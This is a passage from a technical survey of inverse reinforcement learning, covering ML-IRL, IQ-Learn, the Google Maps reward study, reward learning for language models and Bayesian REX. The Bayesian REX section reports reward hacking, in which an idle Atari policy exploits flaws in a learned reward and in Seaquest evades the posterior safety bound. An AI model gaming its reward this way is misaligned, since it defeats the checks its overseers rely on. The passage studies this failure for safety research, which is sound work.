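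Transfer provides better evidence for ML-IRL. Zeng and colleagues repeated the adversarial IRL paper's test of moving a learned reward from a healthy ant to a disabled one. The state-only version of ML-IRL scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 130 for adversarial IRL and −1 for IQ-Learn. Its score was about 59 per cent of the 320 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. ML-IRL scored 222 when it trained directly on the disabled ant, using demonstrations from the healthy one.

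### Why a sampler gains less from a warm start

ML-IRL is fast because it starts each solve from the previous solution (warm starting). Successive rewards in a gradient search are close together, so the previous policy is nearly right for the next reward.

A sampler can also use warm starts, as PolicyWalk does, but it has to explore the whole posterior, so the reward moves much further. In the ten-trial example from the first section, a gradient search that starts at d = 0 moves d by 1.39 to reach the maximum-likelihood estimate. A random walk with steps of 0.1 needs about 32 steps, a total path length of 3.2, to drift one posterior standard deviation. For 100 effective samples it would travel about 320, or 230 times as far as the search, and the policy would have to be updated along the whole path.

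Smaller steps also help a sampler less than they help a gradient search. Halving the step size in a gradient search halves the policy's lag and doubles the number of steps needed, whereas halving it in a random-walk sampler quadruples the number of steps. Neither ML-IRL paper tests a sampler, so it is unknown how large this disadvantage is on a real task.

### Reading a reward off the Q-values

IQ-Learn takes a different route around the nested loops. The soft Bellman equation defines Q-values in terms of a reward. Moving one term to the other side gives the reward in terms of the Q-values:

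r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

This is the inverse Bellman equation. It takes only one pass, unlike a forward solve, because the Q-values are given. Garg and colleagues prove that tables of Q-values and reward functions correspond one-to-one.

For example, take two states, X and Y, with γ = 0.5. In each state the demonstrator can stay or move to the other state, and both actions always work. Suppose the Q-values are those in the table. Then V(X) = ln 4, or 1.39, and V(Y) = ln 8, or 2.08. After discounting, these are 0.69 and 1.04.

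| Action | Q-value | Probability of the action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 1/4 | X | 0 − 0.69 = −0.69 |
| Move from X | 1.10 | 3/4 | Y | 1.10 − 1.04 = 0.06 |
| Stay in Y | 1.79 | 3/4 | Y | 1.79 − 1.04 = 0.75 |
| Move from Y | 0.69 | 1/4 | X | 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 |

The Q-values determine both the policy and the reward, so IQ-Learn adjusts only the Q-values. In one of its main versions it maximises

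J(Q) = E_D[r(s, a) − r(s, a)²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where r comes from the inverse Bellman equation, E_D is a discounted average over the demonstrated states and actions, and the last average is over starting states. Without the squared term, this is the formula for L(θ) from the section on maximum entropy IRL, multiplied by 1 − γ. The squared term penalises large rewards, which helps to select one reward among the many that fit. J is concave in the Q-values, although not in the weights of a neural network that represents them.

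In practice, IQ-Learn replaces the sum over next states with sampled transitions, which takes about 15 lines of changes to existing soft Q-learning code. When actions are continuous, as on robots, computing V requires an integral over all actions. This is usually infeasible, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy to approximate the integral. It then alternates between updating the Q-values and the policy, much as ML-IRL does with the reward and the policy.

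Given 20 demonstrations and about 300,000 steps of play, IQ-Learn matched the expert on the Atari game Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. GAIL was still near random after a million steps. Without access to the environment, IQ-Learn also outperformed AVRIL, the approximate Bayesian method Chan and van der Schaar introduced the same year, on three smaller control tasks. Later, Bayesian methods also used the inverse Bellman equation to avoid forward solves.

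### A reward tied to its dynamics

On Hopper, the rewards that IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. However, correlation ignores any constant added to the reward, which can matter in a task like Hopper where episodes end early. It also does not test whether the reward is useful in a new environment. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents simple transfer.

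This can go badly wrong in the two-state example. IQ-Learn computes a reward for each observed transition as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), so it doesn't need the transition probabilities. Suppose that moving from X now fails half the time and leaves the agent in X. A successful move still gets a reward of 0.06, but a failed one gets a higher reward, 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, because the formula subtracts the value of the next state and X has a lower value than Y.

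The move now earns 0.23 on average, and the average discounted value of the next state is 0.87. These add up to the old Q-value, 1.10. The same cancellation happens in every state and under any dynamics. The optimal soft policy for these transition rewards is therefore always the old policy, and an agent in X would still try to move three-quarters of the time even if moving never worked.

This may explain IQ-Learn's score of −1 on the disabled ant. Zeng and colleagues attribute the score to dependence on the dynamics and to errors in the learned Q-values, which do not satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly. Averaging the rewards over the original dynamics and then fixing them for each state and action would prevent the cancellation. Garg and colleagues suggest, as future work, fitting a separate reward model to the trained Q-values. But the fixed reward could still contain shaping terms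 that depend on the original environment, which is the problem adversarial IRL tried to solve with a state-only reward.

### When maximum likelihood and min-max IRL agree

ML-IRL's update follows the gradient of L(θ), which, with a finite dataset, only approximates the likelihood of the recorded actions. Maximising L(θ) is equivalent to what Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call min-max IRL in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Min-max IRL looks for the reward under which the best policy outperforms the demonstrator by the smallest margin, counting the entropy bonus. IQ-Learn starts from the same problem and adds a penalty.

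The two objectives differ by a sum of terms that measure luck. Each term is the value of a state the demonstrator reached, minus the value they could expect when they chose the action. These terms average to zero with unlimited data and vanish when transitions are deterministic. With limited data and random transitions, the two objectives can lead to different rewards.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses 20 times between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that succeeds half the time. Failure is worth 0 and success is worth an unknown reward, w. The demonstrator gambles 10 times and happens to succeed 8 times. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices. The demonstrator gambled half the time, so they seem indifferent, and the estimate is w = 0. Min-max IRL matches the observed success rate of 8 in 20. A policy can achieve this only by gambling 80 per cent of the time, which implies w/2 = ln 4, or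 w of about 2.8. This estimate is higher because min-max IRL attributes the demonstrator's lucky successes to a preference for gambling.

Min-max IRL has the advantage of a convex objective, while the likelihood objective is generally not convex when transitions are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could be more accurate in that setting, but they leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable.

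Their main result is that two measures of error fall as 1/n when min-max IRL learns a linear reward from n demonstrations. The first is the squared error in the weights, which counts errors more heavily in weights that affect behaviour more. The second is the excess KL divergence, which is how much worse the learned policy predicts the demonstrator than the best available weights would. Earlier error bounds for IRL fell only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound tenfold required 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

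In that case, the expected excess divergence is about d/(2n) for d weights, by standard large-sample theory. The taxi study had 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, which gives roughly 0.006 per trip if the maximum entropy model is right. The maximum entropy model and the action-based model differed by 1.06 in average log-probability. For those drivers, the choice of demonstrator model probably mattered far more than the uncertainty in the weights.

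This analysis is theoretical and covers only the exact solution of the optimisation problem, for linear rewards with bounded features and a fixed number of steps, so it does not extend to the neural rewards in the robot experiments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assume that every change in the weights would change the demonstrator's behaviour. If one combination of weights has no effect on behaviour, their result can still apply to the others. But no number of demonstrations would determine that combination, and a Bayesian posterior would stay as wide in that direction as the prior allows.

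## Likelihood fitting at the largest scale: Google Maps and language models

An IRL problem can be large in its number of states, reward parameters or demonstrations, and each affects inference differently. More states slow every forward solve, whichever method is used. With more reward parameters, a random-walk sampler needs more proposals, but a gradient search still gets the whole gradient from one solve. More demonstrations slow a sampler that compares the probability of the entire dataset under two rewards, whereas a gradient search can use a small batch for each step. More data also narrows the posterior, so a point estimate omits less uncertainty.

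The 2008 taxi study was large in only one of the three respects, its number of states. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, by Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google, was larger in all three.

### A reward for every road

The worldwide road graph has about 200 million states, each a road segment. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips people made with navigation on, after removing trips with loops, poor GPS readings or unusual length. The average drive covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments.

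For Google Maps, the researchers tried a linear reward with 3,900 parameters worldwide, a small neural network with 144,000, and a much larger reward with 360 million. The largest had a separate parameter for every edge of the graph, meaning every permitted move from one road segment to the next. A penalty on the absolute size of these parameters kept most of them near zero and makes the result a MAP estimate with a Laplacian prior. Training started from Google's existing way of scoring routes, which combines predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

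The main measure is how often the route with the highest reward exactly matches the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, Barnes and colleagues report a rise from 42.8 per cent with the existing costs to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, they report a relative gain of 24.1 per cent. Their abstract describes both gains as global, but the second comes from only nine test cities.

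The next table shows the percentage of exact matches for driving in those nine cities. The existing costs scored 42.7%. The Boltzmann row shows results for the MAP version of Bayesian IRL, and the last row shows results for a new method explained below.

| Method | Linear reward | Neural network | One parameter per edge | Network plus edge parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
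| Boltzmann, MAP | 45.2 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| Receding-horizon planning | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

Most of the variation comes from the reward model. Replacing a linear reward with the largest reward model adds almost five points to either probabilistic method, while the new method leads maximum entropy by about 0.2 points. Barnes and colleagues call that lead statistically significant, but by an unusually loose threshold, with p-values of 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers.

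The edge parameters partly correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive correction for that segment and stopped sending drivers on a long detour. The correction improves the routes, but it is hardly a human preference and would be useless in another city.

Maximum entropy matched more routes with edge parameters alone than with the linear reward, but its probabilities were worse. Its average negative log-likelihood on the test trips was 26.7, compared with 4.4 for the linear reward. The model must have assigned almost zero probability to some of the routes people took. Adding the neural network brought the figure down to 2.9. Google only needed the best route, so this overconfidence did little harm, but it would matter to anyone using the probabilities.

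The Google study's 110 million trips were also few relative to its number of edge parameters. It had about 28,000 trips per parameter for the linear reward but only 0.3 per edge parameter, compared with about 84 training trips per weight in the taxi study. If a trip contains 100 moves, each edge gets about 30 on average, and quiet roads get far fewer. A posterior over the linear weights would probably have been very narrow, but one over the edge parameters would have stayed wide for many of them.

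### Four ways to make the forward solve cheaper

The first technique compresses the graph. The solver stores it as an array with a row for each segment and enough columns for the segment with the most exits, so most of the array is padding. Barnes and colleagues split segments with many exits into several with fewer, which loses no information. They also merged every segment with a single exit into the next one, since there is no choice to make there, and summed their features. Merging is exact for a linear reward and approximate for a neural network. Together the two steps made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no change in accuracy.

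They also divided the world into regions and trained separate reward parameters for each region in parallel, using that region's demonstrations. The learned preferences were partly local, since a reward trained in one region did worse in another.

A third saving comes from better initial values. The backward pass of maximum entropy IRL normally starts with no information except at the destination, and each step carries that information one segment further. It therefore needs at least as many steps as there are segments between the destination and the most distant point. Barnes and colleagues instead set each segment's initial value to the return of its best single route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly. The correct value is the log of a sum over all routes, including the best one, so this initial value is never too high and is closer than the usual one. This change made training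 16 per cent faster.

Receding-horizon inverse planning, the fourth technique, stops the backward pass early. It starts from the same best-route values, applies soft value iteration H times, and treats the traveller as following the best route after the first H steps. It reduces to the Boltzmann model when H = 1, to maximum entropy when H is unlimited, and to maximum margin planning when H = 0 and the reward includes the margin.

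The fork from the first section, with one exit on the left and two on the right, shows the effect of H. After one step, both paths have a value of 1, so the traveller takes each half the time. After a second step, the right path's value includes both exits and rises to 1 + ln 2, so the traveller goes right two-thirds of the time.

On the road network, H = 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh up all the routes for the next stretch and simplify the rest of the trip. This is plausible, but the differences in accuracy are too small to be much evidence of how people choose routes.

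A finite horizon also prevents the sum over routes from diverging. Without one, the sum has infinitely many terms, because drivers can circle a block any number of times. If every segment offers two ways to continue, the number of routes doubles with each added segment, so the sum is finite only if the reward per segment is below −ln 2, or about −0.69. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the maximum entropy loss when rewards came close to zero, and they managed these by carefully choosing the initialisation, learning rates and stopping conditions.

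### Which savings need a single reward

A sampler could use all four techniques. Compression depends mainly on the shape of the graph, and the improved initial values can be recomputed for any reward. Splitting the world into regions might help a sampler even more than it helps a gradient search. The regions share no parameters or data, so their posteriors are independent if their priors are. Each region could then have its own chain, with fewer parameters to explore. Stopping the backward pass early would bias a sampler targeting the maximum entropy posterior, but each value of H also defines its own demonstrator model, whose likelihood the algorithm computes exactly.

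Serving routes to users doesn't require a point estimate either. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the posterior mean is enough to choose the route with the best expected return, and it takes up the same space as a point estimate. Google could therefore still store one reward per edge and precompute shortcuts for fast searches, which would be impractical with many sampled rewards.

Training on small batches saves computation, and this saving does depend on looking for a single reward. Barnes and colleagues used eight trips at a time, whereas the standard acceptance step requires the probability of every trip. Their final training run took 1.4 GPU-years for 110 million trips, or about 0.4 GPU-seconds per trip. At that rate, one acceptance decision over the whole dataset would take about as much computation as the entire training run.

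That estimate is somewhat too high, because evaluating the likelihood doesn't require the forward pass or the gradient. Barnes and colleagues suggest, as future work, sharing one backward pass among trips to the same destination, which would reduce the estimate further. But at PolicyWalk's rate of about 32 changes per parameter, 360 million parameters would require over 11 billion proposals for each effective sample. The number of parameters and the amount of data therefore made exact random-walk sampling infeasible here. For the linear reward, the amount of data would have been the main obstacle.

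### Text as a decision process

Language models also generate sequences of decisions. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. The transitions are therefore known and deterministic, so the learner doesn't need a model of the dynamics, and the terms that separate min-max IRL from maximum likelihood vanish.

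For a language model, each text is a state. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so no algorithm can make a backward pass over them all. Language models usually learn from demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to give a high probability to each token of a good response. This fits a policy by maximum likelihood, without an explicit reward.

Two studies tested whether reward learning could do better with the same demonstrations. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) adapted IQ-Learn. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), four of whom had also developed ML-IRL, adapted that method. The table compares the sizes of these problems with those of the two road networks.

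| Case | States | Reward parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh taxis | over 300,000 | 22 | about 1,850 trips |
| Google Maps | 200 million | 3,900 to 360 million | 110 million trips |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | too many to list | 250 million to 3 billion | up to 285 million examples |
| Li, Li and colleagues | too many to list | 1 billion to 7 billion | 10,000 or 50,000 responses |

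Using a language model always increases the number of states and reward parameters, but the dataset can be small. With 10,000 responses and a billion parameters, the demonstrations alone leave the reward very uncertain, although pretraining provides a lot of information that acts like a prior.

### Supervised fine-tuning already fits a reward

It is not obvious that IRL should improve on supervised fine-tuning at all. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of IQ-Learn, with no discounting and no penalty on the reward. For a response of T tokens, the IQ-Learn objective is then

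Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1 and V is zero at the end of the text. Each V except V(s₀) appears one term too early. Regrouping them gives

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σ ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is the log-probability of the response, the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning maximises.

So if the reward can be any function of the text and the next token, maximum-likelihood IRL adds nothing to the policy. Any improvement has to come from restricting the reward or from training on text the model generates as well as on the demonstrations.

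Li, Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of limiting the reward with an example of one prompt and three possible responses. The original model finds all three equally likely, and the only demonstration is the third. Supervised fine-tuning eventually gives that response a probability of 100 per cent. Their method rewards responses but penalises departures from the original model, with the penalty weighted by β. If rewards must lie between 0 and 2β, the third response gets a probability of 79 per cent. Without a cap on the reward, its probability would again go to 100 per cent.

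### Penalising the implied reward

Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrite IQ-Learn as supervised fine-tuning plus a penalty. Apart from scaling, the learner minimises the average of

−ln π(a | s) + λ[V(s) + ln π(a | s) − γV(s′)]²

over the demonstrated tokens. The bracket is the reward that the inverse Bellman equation implies, and λ = 0 gives ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The penalty connects each token's probability to the value of the text that follows, and it can be computed without generating any new text.

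They tested T5 models on summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems, and a small PaLM 2 model on mathematics, summarisation and translation. They describe the gains in task performance as "small but notable". In English-to-German translation, supervised fine-tuning scored 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while seven versions of their method with different penalties scored between 33.7 and 35.7. The outputs also varied more from sample to sample, and the T5 model overfitted less on small datasets. An update took 4 to 44 per cent longer than a supervised one.

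Generating new text during training was much slower and improved accuracy very little, although it made the outputs more varied. Wulfmeier and colleagues think the accuracy gain was small because a language model cannot return to an earlier state after a bad token. They tested this idea in a small artificial MDP with noisy moves. Training on the agent's own behaviour raised the success rate by over 11 per cent when the agent could recover from a mistake. The advantage was much smaller and uncertain when it could not.

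The adversarial method GAIL was harder to train, and it was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2. Because a language model's output determines when the episode ends, the problem with early endings seen in adversarial IRL returned. When rewards were positive, the model often generated text until it reached the maximum length.

No true reward exists for these tasks, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the learned rewards with task scores. In versions that also trained on some generated text, the learned rewards had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard summarisation score and 0.43 with BLEU, but only 0.17 with correct answers in mathematics. Rewards from plain supervised fine-tuning had correlations close to zero. The penalised rewards therefore contain some information about quality, but optimising a reward this weakly related to correctness could easily go wrong.

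### Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own text

Li, Li and colleagues assign one reward to a whole response. For a given reward r, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and divides by a normalising sum over all possible responses. As in guided cost learning, they use samples in place of that sum. The learner raises the reward of a demonstrated response and lowers the reward of one the current model generated for the same prompt.

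Their first algorithm trains separate reward and policy models. Their second avoids a separate reward model by using β times the log-ratio of the new and original models' probabilities as the reward. It needs about as much memory as supervised fine-tuning but takes extra time to generate the responses.

They tested the second algorithm on 50,000 demonstrations and averaged the scores over six standard benchmarks. The best of four settings raised the average for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 37.27 to 37.69, while supervised fine-tuning left it unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already had supervised fine-tuning rose from 59.48 to 61.03. However, SPIN, an earlier method that their algorithm includes as a special case, reached 61.02. The Zephyr results support training models by comparing demonstrations with generated text, but give almost no reason to prefer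 the new algorithm to SPIN.

The first algorithm used a one-billion-parameter reward model and 10,000 demonstrations, and it also beat supervised fine-tuning when scored by a separate reward model. That separate model had selected the demonstrations, so the result mainly shows that the algorithm was better than fine-tuning at learning what that model scores highly. In practice, Li, Li and colleagues ran only one round, training the reward on the whole dataset before updating the policy. Their convergence bound has a 1/T term for T rounds, so it guarantees very little when T is 1.

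### Getting more from the recovered reward

The reward produced by supervised fine-tuning is hard to use to improve the same model. The token log-probabilities are a shaped version of that reward, and with an entropy bonus the best policy for them is the fine-tuned model itself. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. Further reinforcement learning then favours tokens that became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning, which in effect pushes the model further in the same direction.

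On four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the resulting responses beat those of the supervised models in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the checkpoint, the win rate fell below 50 per cent in 11 of 12 tests. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to a preference for short responses, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token lowers the total. The improvement therefore depends on using the checkpoint, which does not follow from the equivalence with IQ-Learn. Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that errors in the reward are no larger than a multiple of errors in the policy, but the proof assumes a penalty on the reward, while the equivalence assumes none.

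Several recent methods return to adversarial training and focus on reasoning, where the rewards that Wulfmeier and colleagues recovered were weakest. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial IRL to written reasoning and uses the learned reward to train the model, rank its answers and locate errors. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) needs only questions with expert answers, and trains a reasoning model together with a critic that tries to distinguish the model's answers from the expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026) also needs no expert reasoning and uses a judge model's probability as the only reward. All three learn a reward signal from demonstrations without estimating a posterior over rewards.

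## Changing the evidence to make the posterior cheap: Bayesian REX (2020)

The samplers described so far need a forward solve for almost every reward they propose, because the probability of a demonstrated action depends on Q-values. To avoid this, Brown and Niekum (2019) considered computing Q-values faster, but instead chose a new likelihood that doesn't contain them. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from rankings of whole trajectories instead of from individual actions. They introduced it in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, and Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) published a fuller version in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

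### A likelihood without Q-values

Suppose someone watches two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, and prefers τ₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise comparisons, gives this answer the probability

P(τ₂ preferred) = exp(βR(τ₂)) / (exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))),

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory and β reflects how reliable the answers are. The likelihood of a set of rankings is a product of such factors, one for each compared pair. Computing it only requires adding up rewards along recorded trajectories. The learner doesn't need to know what an optimal agent would have done, and it doesn't need access to the environment.

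With β = 1, this is the maximum entropy route model restricted to two possible routes. Guided cost learning had to estimate its normalising term from robot runs, but here the term is a sum of two known numbers.

This likelihood changes the posterior itself as well as making it faster to compute. PolicyWalk infers rewards from a demonstrator's actions, while Bayesian REX uses a judge's ranking of several attempts. The attempts can all be poor as long as the ranking is right. T-REX, an earlier method from the same research group, had already used this likelihood to find a single reward.

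### From pixels to 64 unknown weights

A likelihood without Q-values still leaves the problem of exploring a neural network's many parameters. Brown and colleagues avoid most of it by sampling only the network's last layer:

1. Train a network to convert each state, a stack of four greyscale video frames, into a vector of 64 features, φ(s).
2. Freeze the network and define the reward as R(s) = w·φ(s), so that the 64 weights in w are the only unknowns.
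3. Run every recorded trajectory through the network once and store the sum of its features, Φ.
4. Propose new weights by adding a little Gaussian noise to the current ones and rescaling the result to length 1.
5. Compute w·Φ for each trajectory, work out the likelihood, and accept or reject the proposal by the same rule as PolicyWalk.
6. Repeat from step 4.

As in the taxi model, the returns under a linear reward can be computed from the stored sums alone. For 12 trajectories, this takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, regardless of the length of the trajectories or the size of the frozen network.

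Suppose there are only two features, the number of enemies destroyed and the number of frames survived, in hundreds. Learned features have no such labels, but the arithmetic is the same. Trajectory τ₁ has the stored sums (4, 5), τ₂ has (6, 6), and the judge prefers τ₂. The current weights, (0.6, 0.8), give returns of 6.4 and 8.4. With β = 1, the judge's answer has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. The sampler then proposes the weights (0.8, −0.6), under which surviving longer lowers the return. The returns are now 0.2 and 1.2, and the answer has probability 0.73. If both sets of weights have the same prior probability, the sampler accepts the proposal with probability 0.73 / 0.88, or about 0.83.

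The sampler drew 100,000 reward samples in about five minutes using only a laptop's CPU. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on a GPU for a single sample, so 100,000 samples would take over a century. The five minutes exclude training the features beforehand and training a policy afterwards. Policy training used 50 million frames of play. Bayesian REX therefore still needs a forward solve to produce a policy, but only one, after inference.

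The samples are also far from independent. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 in most of the games, so each proposal moves the vector of 64 weights by about 0.04. Even if the sampler accepted every proposal, a random walk would need about 600 steps to travel a distance of 1. A run of 200,000 steps therefore gives at most a few hundred effective samples in directions that the rankings don't determine. That is enough to estimate a mean well, but estimates of the distribution's tails are less certain.

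### Scores on five Atari games

Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents and ranked all 66 pairs by the true game score, which they hid from the learner. After sampling, they trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The table shows average scores over 30 episodes.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | T-REX | GAIL |
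|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both versions of Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game. GAIL is trained to match its demonstrations, so it has little chance of exceeding them. T-REX is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same rankings as Bayesian REX, and the version using the posterior mean beat T-REX in three of the five games.

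These scores show that a sampler can work from raw pixels with little loss of performance, provided that someone supplies the rankings. They don't show that averaging over rewards improves the policy. The mean reward did far better than the MAP reward in Enduro, slightly worse in Beam Rider and Breakout, and better in the other two games. In Brown and Niekum's earlier experiments, with features trained on the rankings alone, the MAP reward did better in four of the same five games.

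### Lower bounds on a policy's return

Brown and colleagues used the posterior mainly to judge policies. A policy's expected return is also linear in the weights, so they played each policy 100 times, averaged its summed features, and took the dot product of that average with each sampled weight vector. This gives a distribution over the policy's return. Its 5th percentile is a lower bound that the true return should exceed with 95 per cent probability, if the posterior is right. The bound is in units of the learned reward, not game points, so it is mainly useful for comparing policies.

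If the two sets of weights in the two-feature example were the only candidates, their posterior probabilities would be 0.55 and 0.45. An active policy with average features (8, 8) has a return of 11.2 under the first reward and 1.6 under the second, with a mean of 6.8. An idle policy that destroys nothing but survives for 10,000 frames, with features (0, 100), has returns of 80 and −60. Its mean is higher, at 16.5, but it does terribly under the second reward, which is almost as probable as the first.

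Brown and colleagues tested this kind of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in the learned reward. They compared an idle policy, which scores zero in every game, with four checkpoints of an agent trained on the true score. The table compares the idle policy with the latest checkpoint.

| Game | Latest checkpoint, mean | Latest checkpoint, lower bound | Idle policy, mean | Idle policy, lower bound |
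|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

The lower bound was most useful in Beam Rider, where it showed that the idle policy was poor despite its high mean. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean was enough to show this. In Breakout, the idle policy's bound was below that of the latest checkpoint but still above that of the weakest one, which was 0.5. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points there but had a bound of −370.2. It hit layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so high posterior uncertainty about it was reasonable. A low bound can therefore result from unfamiliar behaviour as well as from a bad policy.

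In Seaquest the bound failed completely. Dividing each mean by the episode length gives between 0.022 and 0.025 per step for all four checkpoints and for the idle policy, which suggests that the posterior had learned to reward little besides survival. Nearly all the samples agreed on this, so the problem did not show up in their spread. Adding one ranked segment of idle play lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. In Breakout, adding one idle trajectory and one from the MAP policy also corrected the order. This repair works well, but it requires someone to anticipate or notice the bad behaviour first.

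The bound is also less reliable for a policy trained on the learned reward. In 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, Bayesian REX's own policy had a lower bound of 38.1 and an actual score of 649, while a policy trained on the true score had a lower bound of 19.5 and an actual score of 2,135. Training favours behaviour that the learned reward overvalues, and taking the 5th percentile can't correct an error that most of the samples share. Brown and colleagues say the bounds are safe only if the features are good, the chain mixes rapidly and the preferences are accurate.

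### Obtaining the rankings

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this approach very effective for its task but objected that preferences are not always available. They were interested in medicine, where hospital records show what doctors did but don't rank the treatments. Brown and colleagues point out that rankings can be generated automatically, either by adding noise to a policy and assuming that noisier behaviour is worse, or by recording an agent as it learns and assuming that it improves.

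The gridworld experiments suggest how much these substitutes lose. On 6 × 6 grids with four known features, PolicyWalk-style Bayesian IRL lost 0.009 in policy value with 20 optimal demonstrations. Bayesian REX lost 0.006 with 20 random trajectories and a true ranking, but 0.034 with only the optimal demonstrations, ranked above random play. With two ranked trajectories it lost 1.779, compared with 0.044 for Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations.

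Comparing two trajectories provides at most one bit of information. A demonstration is more informative because every action in it is evidence against the alternatives, but extracting that information requires a forward solve. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses demonstrations to form a rough prior and comparisons to refine it. In numerical experiments, this was much more efficient than actively choosing comparisons without demonstrations.

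The likelihood also treats the 66 Atari comparisons as independent, even though they all come from one ranking of 12 trajectories. A complete ranking contains at most 29 bits, because there are about 479 million possible orders, while 66 independent comparisons could contain up to 66 bits. The posterior may therefore be narrower than the evidence justifies. Brown and colleagues also used the same rankings both to help train the features and to infer the weights. Leaving the rankings out of feature training didn't solve this problem, because policies then scored zero in Enduro and below 200 in Beam Rider.

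### Uncertainty in the frozen layers

Bayesian REX assumes the frozen features are correct. If the network gives two situations the same features, every sampled reward function assigns them the same reward, however different they are. The posterior cannot represent the possibility that a relevant feature is missing.

An ensemble avoids this restriction by training several complete networks, whose features can differ. Brown and colleagues trained five T-REX networks with different random seeds. The ensemble's mean predicted return was lower for the idle policy than for any of the four checkpoints in every game, including Seaquest. But in Breakout and Seaquest it was highest for the weakest checkpoint, whereas Bayesian REX ordered the checkpoints correctly apart from a near-tie in Seaquest. The ensemble wasn't trained on the additional tasks that helped shape Bayesian REX's features, such as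 predicting the next state, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing those features.

Reward models for language models now offer a larger test. Developers train these models on people's choices between pairs of responses, with the same Bradley-Terry likelihood. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating their uncertainty, including a Bayesian linear head on a frozen language model. This replaces MCMC with a Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate, like the one in the ten-trial example from the first section. For a response with features z, the uncertainty in the reward is

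u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose λ = 1 and the data contain 99 comparisons, in which the responses always differ by 1 in the first feature and never in the second. Then u is 0.1 for a response with features (1, 0) and 1 for a response with features (0, 1). The uncertainty is high where the comparisons provided no information, but only along features that the frozen model already has.

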